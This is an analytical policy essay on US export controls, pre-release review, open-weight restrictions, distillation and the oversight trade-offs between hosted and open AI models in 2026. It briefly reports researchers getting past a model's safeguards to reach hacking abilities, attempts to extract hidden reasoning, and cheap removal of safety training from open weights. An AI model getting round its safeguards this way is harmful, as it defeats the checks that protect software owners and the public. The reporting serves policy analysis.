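On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its newest models. This was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on a single company without issuing a general rule. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones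 at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Accounts differ on the reason for the controls. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that another American company had gone to senior officials. Researchers had apparently found a way past the models' safeguards to their full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details, and that the technique it had seen amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said this had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

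Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but a person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If so, officials reversed their own decision within days. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

#### The legal grounds

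Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the action an unprecedented use of export control law. Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power that an export control expert said the department had never used. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

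Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but it finds several weak points in the legal reasoning.

- Export rules define controlled "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify any such item. An earlier rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had controlled model weights but not models as such.
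- Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely, without handing over the code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.
- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

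Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside. No court had ruled before Commerce began easing the controls. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. It also promised early access to its models for testing and staff for joint research, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments or circumstances changed.

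The government kept Anthropic from selling two of its products for eighteen days. This only slightly resembles the 1956 sales bar, which restricted AT&T's business but still let it give Unix to universities. Anthropic could not let foreigners use its models even for free. The outcome looks more like 1956, since the company accepted continuing duties and the government dropped its action. But AT&T's terms went before a judge and only a court could change them, while the Commerce Department set Anthropic's terms and can withdraw them on its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

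On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default".

### The voluntary review before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for much the same purpose. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to devise secret tests of models' hacking ability. Any model that passed a threshold on those tests would be a "covered frontier model", and its developer could give the government access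 to it for up to thirty days before release.

Officials showed the finished framework to companies on 4 August, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its main terms. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though it defines neither of those phrases clearly. During the review the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to hand over models close to their final form.

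The review is hard to assess because the White House has not published the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

The review is not legally binding, but many observers doubt that labs are free to refuse it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the review a de facto licensing regime in June, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later reached much the same view, though the two think tanks agree on little else. A developer that skips the review does so knowing that the government took Anthropic's products off the market without a public process. Still, the government would need some other power to stop a lab that refused.

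#### The exemption for open models

The framework does not cover open models, and it includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exemption might give Chinese open models a boost that officials probably did not want.

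The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report on the exemption by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that an exempt model might have to go through the review later if its abilities jumped. A later review would be odd, because the government could test the model but its developer could no longer recall it.

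### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how far they go, but each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when a model harms third parties through behavior the developer did not intend. It would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities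 grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

None of this is law. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, so some version has a better chance of passing than before, but President Trump would still have to sign it. A regulator backed by statute would address one of Anthropic's complaints. In its June statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out by Congress that was "transparent, fair, clear".

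### Limits aimed at open weights

American officials became more interested in restricting open weights after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) described the dispute that followed as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories that release open models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

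Officials had been considering restrictions since 2025. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists several, none of which the government had adopted by August:

- an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach;
- adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements, which would in effect cut off American access to their models without a licence;
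- restrictions based on the security of supply chains;
- an official advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models.

Industry objected to broad restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that open weights increase competition, lower costs and prevent customers from being locked into one supplier. Its signatories compare open weights to earlier software that gave American engineers "a shared foundation of knowledge". The comparison is somewhat generous to open weights, since engineers could read the source code of that software. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them. The letter also serves its publishers' interests, because Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computers to run them.

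Anthropic sells hosted models and so competes with free weights, but it also opposed a ban. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated one and that open models without dangerous abilities "are a public good". He instead proposed export controls on powerful AI chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. A week later, the White House chose the opposite of compulsory testing. All three measures would probably help Anthropic commercially, and they would burden its Chinese rivals more than Anthropic itself, though that does not make them wrong.

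#### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The advisory creates no new offence, and distillation is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors, but only by contract, just as Unix licensees were bound to secrecy by contract.

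Officials and people in the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

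Distillation partly resembles the independent rewrites of Unix, because the copier never sees the original's weights. But Tanenbaum could write Minix from published ideas, while a company that distils a model needs large numbers of its answers. A lab can therefore hinder distillation by blocking accounts, which AT&T could not have done to Minix.

#### Tighter releases abroad

Some of the pressure on open weights now comes from China itself. In October 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls, which researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, read as a possible retreat from its long support for open weights. Chinese developers have also become more selective about what they release. Moonshot cut the hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, its November flagship, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to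 US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba may have acted for commercial reasons alone, much as OpenAI did after GPT-2.

### Whether model weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are most suspicious of laws that require permission before publication, and a licensing requirement for releasing weights might be one. The precedents concern source code. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about export controls on encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

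Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning does not carry over to weights, because they work mainly as instructions for a machine and people do not use them to express ideas to each other. An opposing essay on the legal site Lawfare calls language models "models of expressive activity" because developers make them from human writing. It concludes that courts should apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a third position, that a chatbot's answers are not really messages from one human to another, though some AI laws could still violate the Constitution.

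Rozenshtein seems to have the stronger argument about the weights themselves, since people cannot study them as they can source code. His argument is weaker when a law restricts weights because of what the model might say rather than what it might help someone do.

Whether model weights are speech was still unsettled in October 2026, when *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommended that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. The Supreme Court required such protections in 1965, when it told film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. The June letter to Anthropic met none of those conditions, although it concerned the use of hosted models and no one was trying to publish anything.

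Export law also favours publication. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the export rules have exempted weights once a developer has published them. Under those rules a lab can need a licence to send private weights abroad, but not to send weights it has published online.

### Antitrust law and joint safety commitments

Antitrust law is the most direct link between AT&T's position and that of the labs. The government used the Sherman Act against AT&T's monopoly in 1949. The labs are worried about another part of the act, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

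Felstead explains why labs might want such agreements. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down for safety tests, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind the others. He lists ways they could cooperate directly, such as testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other, sharing safety research and computing power, setting common standards, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, runs a voluntary information-sharing scheme.

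He identifies four kinds of agreement that could cause legal trouble: limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. A joint pause is the riskiest of the proposals because it looks like a limit on output. If rivals agree to hold back a product, customers have less to choose from, whatever the motive. Courts treat some agreements of this type as illegal without considering their benefits.

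Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Customers who sued them and won could collect triple damages.

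Felstead accepts that the fears may be exaggerated but thinks the mere possibility of a lawsuit can stop labs from cooperating. There is also less official guidance than before. Until 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines, issued in 2000, which acknowledged that cooperation between competitors can benefit consumers.

AT&T was as cautious over Unix and never asked the court for guidance in the 1970s. The labs have been more willing to ask. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, and Amodei later asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for a waiver.

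On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because executives can share an opinion without having made an agreement. The Supreme Court has also let competitors lobby the government together since 1961. But the suit gives the labs' lawyers a concrete reason for caution, even if the subscribers lose.

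Felstead proposes two remedies. Congress could model new laws on existing ones that protect joint research and information sharing, and regulators could publish guidance on what labs may do together. One of the existing laws, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against the harm to competition, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners have notified the government. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

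Guidance would be quicker to produce than legislation, but it would protect the labs only from the agencies that issued it. An assurance from the Justice Department would not have prevented the subscribers in the September suit from suing, because they are private plaintiffs, and only Congress can change what private plaintiffs may recover.

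## Do limits on frontier labs speed or slow the spread of open weights?

The effect depends on the limit and on whether "spread" means reaching more users (diffusion) or getting better (capability), since one rule can increase one while reducing the other. Chip restrictions and the labs' own barriers to distillation seem to be holding back the capability of open models, the best of which mostly come from China. Cutting customers off from a hosted model probably increases diffusion by giving them a reason to switch to an open one, but the evidence for this is weaker than proponents suggest.

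Published weights stay in circulation, so they can keep spreading even if limits slow the development of more capable models. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Open models can also become more capable without spreading much. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, so few of the people who could download it in July could run it themselves.

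Some critics of open weights think their spread also slows progress in AI capability, because free models discourage investment in better ones. That would eventually hurt open developers too, since they follow the hosted models. Stout rejects the argument as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. His view is supported by the frontier labs' continued investment while open models trailed them by only a few months, though the labs might have invested even more without that competition.

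### What each limit does

The table's first three effect columns correspond to how legal limits and AT&T's own restrictions affected Unix and Bell's patents. A bar on sales gave AT&T less to lose by sharing, tighter terms made users want substitutes, and a duty to license let rivals learn from its inventions. For AI, a substitute is another model, or another way to get the same capability, for a user who is refused the first model. The entries are predictions of direction, not measurements, and no government has imposed the last three limits on a frontier lab.

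| Limit | A lab's reason to release weights | Demand for substitutes | What rivals can learn or distil | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test and publish the results | Slightly weaker for the largest models | Unchanged | Slightly more | About the same |
| Government review of closed models before release | Slightly stronger, as open models are exempt | Unchanged unless the review drags on | Nothing until release | Up to 30 days shorter |
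| Block on access to a hosted model | Stronger for its rivals | Higher | Less | Longer if rivals were distilling it |
| Limits on chips and rented computing | Unclear | Unchanged | Unchanged | Longer |
| Barriers to distillation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Less | Longer |
| Ban on publishing weights | None for the labs it covers | Higher for foreign open models | Less | Longer if it covers the leading open developers |
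| Sales bar | Much stronger | Higher | More, if the lab releases | Shorter, at least at first |
| Duty to license weights | No longer matters | Lower | Much more | Shorter |

The lag between hosted and open models is counted from the hosted model's public release. If a review before release holds that model back for a month, the measured lag shrinks by a month, but open models don't arrive any sooner.

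A ban on selling models might not work as the limits on AT&T did. Telephone subscribers paid for Bell Labs whether or not AT&T could sell computers. A lab that depends on selling its models would lose the money it needs to train the next one, so it might release its last model and then stop. Google or Meta could more easily use their advertising income to keep training and releasing models they couldn't sell.

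The January 2025 export rule gave labs a small reason to publish their models, because it exempted published weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). A lab that wanted foreign customers to run such a model on their own computers could apply for a licence or publish the weights. The Commerce Department dropped the rule before companies had to comply, so it is unknown whether any lab would have published a model to avoid needing a licence.

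### Commey's model of delay

In Commey's model, a developer has trained an AI system with both helpful and dangerous uses and must decide whether to publish the weights. Well-resourced adversaries, such as a state agency or a criminal group, want to use it for attacks, while defenders, such as the many people who maintain software, want to use it to protect themselves. If the developer keeps the weights private, each group looks for a substitute. It might train its own model, steal or distil one, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a foreign release.

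The model assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long it has already waited. This gives an exponential waiting time. If the rate is λ per year, the probability that the group is still waiting after *t* years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the average wait is 1/λ years. With several independent routes, the group is still waiting only if every route has failed so far, so the probabilities multiply:

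$$\Pr(T>t)=e^{-\lambda_1 t}\,e^{-\lambda_2 t}\,e^{-\lambda_3 t}=e^{-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3)t}$$

This is an exponential waiting time again, and its rate is the sum of the separate rates.

To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each one has the capability and gives later years less weight, at a discount rate ρ. A group that finds a substitute at time *T* has it from then on, which is worth $e^{-\rho T}/\rho$. Averaging over all the possible values of *T* gives

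$$A=\frac{1}{\rho}\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\rho t}\,dt=\frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}$$

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) rises with λ, so the group with the higher λ always has more access. Restriction therefore favours whichever group finds substitutes faster, whether adversaries or defenders.

In Commey's baseline case, adversaries obtain substitutes for a restricted model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, and the discount rate, ρ, is 0.35. After one year of restriction, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. Discounted access would be 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Publishing the weights at once would raise both to the maximum of 2.86, so defenders would gain more.

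#### What the result leaves out

The result is about access, and harm depends on much more. Commey adds a third group, opportunistic attackers, who have almost no way to get a substitute. Publishing the weights gives them nearly the whole capability at once, and nobody can recall the copies. The comparison also changes if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence, or if defenders get substitutes faster than adversaries do. If adversaries get them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability after a year as to the defenders'.

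A developer could instead give selected defenders early access. This helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of that is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

With Commey's values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a one-year head start would succeed about 70 per cent of the time and a thirty-day head start about 18 per cent.

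Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards did best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3, keeping the model private in 18.3 and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Keeping the model private did best in 7.7 per cent of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 per cent when he widened them. All the rates are illustrative, and he notes that nobody has measured how long adversaries and defenders really need.

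### An illustration with three routes

The same arithmetic can describe a developer outside the frontier labs trying to match a hosted model. In this illustration, the developer has three routes, with invented rates that add up to Commey's 0.95.

| Case | Own development | Distillation | Others' releases | Total rate | Average wait (years) | Added delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.05 | – |
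| Distillation gets harder | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.5 |
| Distillation stops | 0.45 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.54 | 5.8 |
| Distillation stops, own development rises by 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| Distillation stops, own development rises by 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.05 | None |
| Chip limits cut own development | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 3.4 |
| Chip limits, and distillation stops | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.22 | 14 |

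If closing distillation makes the developer work hard enough to raise its own rate by 0.30, there is no delay, and any larger response would speed the developer up. But closing two routes together delays the developer by 14 months, much more than the 9-month sum of the separate delays, because it has fewer alternatives left.

Commey's equation for effort suggests that a group is unlikely to fully offset the closing of a route. In it, each group chooses how hard to look for a substitute, and each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. If closing a route lowers the rate a group would have without any effort, the group tries harder, but never hard enough to get back to its old rate. At that rate, the reward for more effort would be the same as before, but the extra effort would be harder, so the group would cut back. A full offset needs outside help, such as a government that starts paying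 for the work.

The waits in the table are longer than those in today's market, where open models have mostly followed hosted ones within four to ten months, so the proportions are more useful. Distillation accounts for just under a third of the starting rate, so losing it lengthens the wait by 46 per cent. A lag of four months would become almost six.

Real routes are also not independent, as Commey acknowledges in general terms by saying that his model rules out common shocks. Many of the "others' releases" come from Chinese laboratories that distil and rent chips themselves, so a rule that affects one of them probably affects the rest. An exponential waiting time also cannot represent the fact that a laboratory halfway through a training run is closer to finishing than one that has just started.

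### Did chip controls slow Chinese labs?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that American chip controls backfired. They write that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tightening, and that the controls may have forced China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient set of technologies "and then give it away".

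The gap did narrow, but we cannot tell from this how wide it would have been without the controls. The controls were also not very tight. Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries without importing them. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3, so the model is poor evidence that a laboratory can do without American chips. In January 2026 Commerce also began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal.

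The United States closed much of the rental route on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them would take at least five months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and real training runs are slower. The limit still allows Chinese companies to train small models this way, but training a new flagship would take unreasonably long.

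Reports of delays appeared almost immediately:

- Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had planned to release its GLM-5.5 in November and then hoped for the end of the year. The new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).
- Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.
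- Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

The first two reports come from the same Reuters interviews with unnamed insiders, who were predicting the effects of a week-old rule. People at a company that wants a rule relaxed may exaggerate its effects. But Tencent and Alibaba spoke publicly, and neither gains from telling investors that it is falling behind.

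If no open model better than K3.1 Pro appeared before mid-2027, the lag would grow from roughly three months in early December to roughly ten. That is close to a worst case, because Amazon and Mistral also publish weights and the rule does not restrict them.

#### How the labs are responding

Chinese companies are already looking for alternatives. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot is trying to rent more computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips. It has also released a stopgap model, GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like a model with two or three trillion.

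The Chinese government is providing the kind of outside push that a full offset would need. It discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, which was better than the domestic chips available to them, because it wanted them to buy from Chinese makers, so part of the shortage is Beijing's own choice. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report, expect the curbs to leave laboratories with fewer chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to speed up domestic production. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is more pessimistic about the laboratories' prospects. Chip factories take years to build, so the delays will probably come well before any offset.

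The claim that chip controls pushed Chinese laboratories towards open release is harder to support. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published weights without facing such controls, while Alibaba faced them and kept Qwen4-Max private. A company short of chips may give up less by publishing its models, as was perhaps the case for Moonshot, but the shortage also leaves it with fewer new models to publish.

Khawam (2026) takes a position between the two camps, arguing in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at "the right chokepoints". The November rule seems to meet that condition, since a developer needs the computing power before there are any weights to publish, and a control on the finished weights would come too late.

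### What blocking hosted models did to demand

In June 2026 the Commerce Department's letter made Anthropic's two newest models unavailable to all customers for eighteen days. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that what followed was not a coincidence. They point out that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. A day later, the city of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised one free of "the risk of export controls".

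The marketing was probably a response to the block, but the models can't have been. Large models take a long time to train, so Z.ai had GLM-5.2 ready, or nearly ready, before the letter. The block may have affected the release date and the advertising, and possibly how many people took an interest.

The essay's best figure on use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of the traffic among its top models in 2026. The rise is weak evidence of the block's effect, because the essay came out on 1 July, less than three weeks after the letter, and nearly all the increase must have come earlier. The two percentages also may not cover the same set of models. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are not typical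 of companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Many of Anthropic's customers did not need an open model to replace Fable 5. According to Lawfare, the public models that Anthropic compared with its own included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models. Customers could have moved to another American hosted model the same day. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article by Michael Aaron Cody for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that this made the block hard for the government to sustain.

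A block on one company should therefore send most of its users to that company's rivals. Open models gain more if users fear that the government could block any American model, because nobody can switch off weights that users have already downloaded. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the June letter did lasting damage to trust, and note that national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are built on Chinese open weights. They do not say that either country chose those weights because of the block.

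A ban on American open weights would probably have a clearer effect. Just Security argues that it would not slow Chinese progress, and that governments, universities and start-ups that cannot afford to build their own models would turn to Chinese ones. That prediction is fairly safe, since many of the leading open models are already Chinese. Tech Policy Press also thinks a ban would be a mistake, but says open models should meet the same safety requirements as closed ones. Such requirements would drive fewer users to Chinese models than a ban would, provided they applied to those models too.

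#### The case for displaced demand

In *The Open Weight Paradox*, a paper that shares its title with the LessWrong essay on export rules, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves demand to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where regulators see less of it. He says only that restrictions "may" displace risks, and none of his four pieces of evidence measures the shift in demand from hosted models to open ones.

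- **Smuggling.** In 2025 the Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. This shows that people evade chip controls, but not how much the controls still kept out.
- **A survey.** Gartner asked 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025 about banned AI tools, and 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using them. The question was about public AI tools that employers had banned, which would include hosted chatbots. It also counted suspicion together with evidence.
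- **Downloadable models.** The model library Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. Many are small variations on other models, and the number says nothing about why people made them.
- **DeepSeek's R1.** A Chinese company produced a strong open model under export controls. One success does not show that the controls caused it, and the company might have done better or sooner with more chips.

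Gomes shows convincingly that controls leak. To show that they also drive people to open models, he would need to compare similar users with and without access to hosted models, before and after a restriction. The June block began and ended on known dates, so it could have provided such a comparison, but Graylin and Rosenwasser give no figures for open models just before and after it.

### How much distillation has contributed

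American officials and people in the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and the figures American labs have published do not resolve the disagreement. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. Both companies compete with Moonshot, and even an accurate count would not measure how much the exchanges improved Moonshot's models.

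Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because the American labs had become better at preventing distillation, according to one of Reuters' sources. Before the new chip rule, Z.ai expected to finish by the end of the year, so the labs' defenses delayed it by perhaps a month or two, and other problems may have caused some of that delay. The chip rule could add several more months. If these accounts are right, losing computing power hurts Z.ai more than losing the ability to distill its rivals' models.

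For Moonshot the two are harder to separate, because both tightened during the same autumn. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the barriers had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot would hardly have looked for new models to copy if it got little out of distillation. The switch also shows the weakness of leaving each lab to protect its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, but Moonshot needed only one strong model that was easier to copy, and Google's and Meta's latest releases were good enough to be attractive.

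## What the spread of open copies means for safety oversight

Overseeing an AI model requires inspecting it, monitoring how people use it, correcting its faults and, if necessary, withdrawing it. A developer that hosts its model can do all of this. Publishing the weights lets everyone inspect the model, but the developer loses most of its ability to monitor, correct or withdraw it.

| Task | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
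|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Outsiders see only the answers, unless the developer grants more | Anyone can study the weights and test the model |
| Monitor | The provider can log every request | A hosting company can log requests on its own servers, but nobody sees private copies |
| Correct | One update reaches every user | Each holder decides whether to install it |
| Withdraw | The provider can close an account or shut the model down | Nobody can recall the copies |

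Anthropic could switch off two models for everyone in June 2026, but Meta could not recall the leaked LLaMA weights. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a host can also limit how much each customer uses a model, look for suspicious patterns and investigate abuse. A host can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

Safety tests also lose much of their value, because anyone with the weights can change a model after it has been tested. Toh and Jain cite researchers who stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Even extra training done for harmless purposes can weaken a model's refusals. A modified copy may therefore fail a test that the original passed, and nobody has to test it before people use it.

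Hosted models are also vulnerable. Researchers have removed a closed model's safety training through its provider's paid customisation service, though a provider can notice this and close the account. Thieves could also steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft up to December 2025, but they warn that many companies' security may not be good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

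### What outsiders can do with the weights

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out 22 days after Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the model. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for the American government, and it could test this one without Z.ai's cooperation. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December and had mixed safeguards.

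Researchers also need the weights for some safety work, because they have to examine a model's internal workings to learn how it arrives at an answer. AISI uses open weights for some of its own research of this kind. Open models also help people who defend computer systems. A hospital can run one on its own machines to look for flaws in its software without sending sensitive data to a supplier, and no supplier can change or retire its copy.

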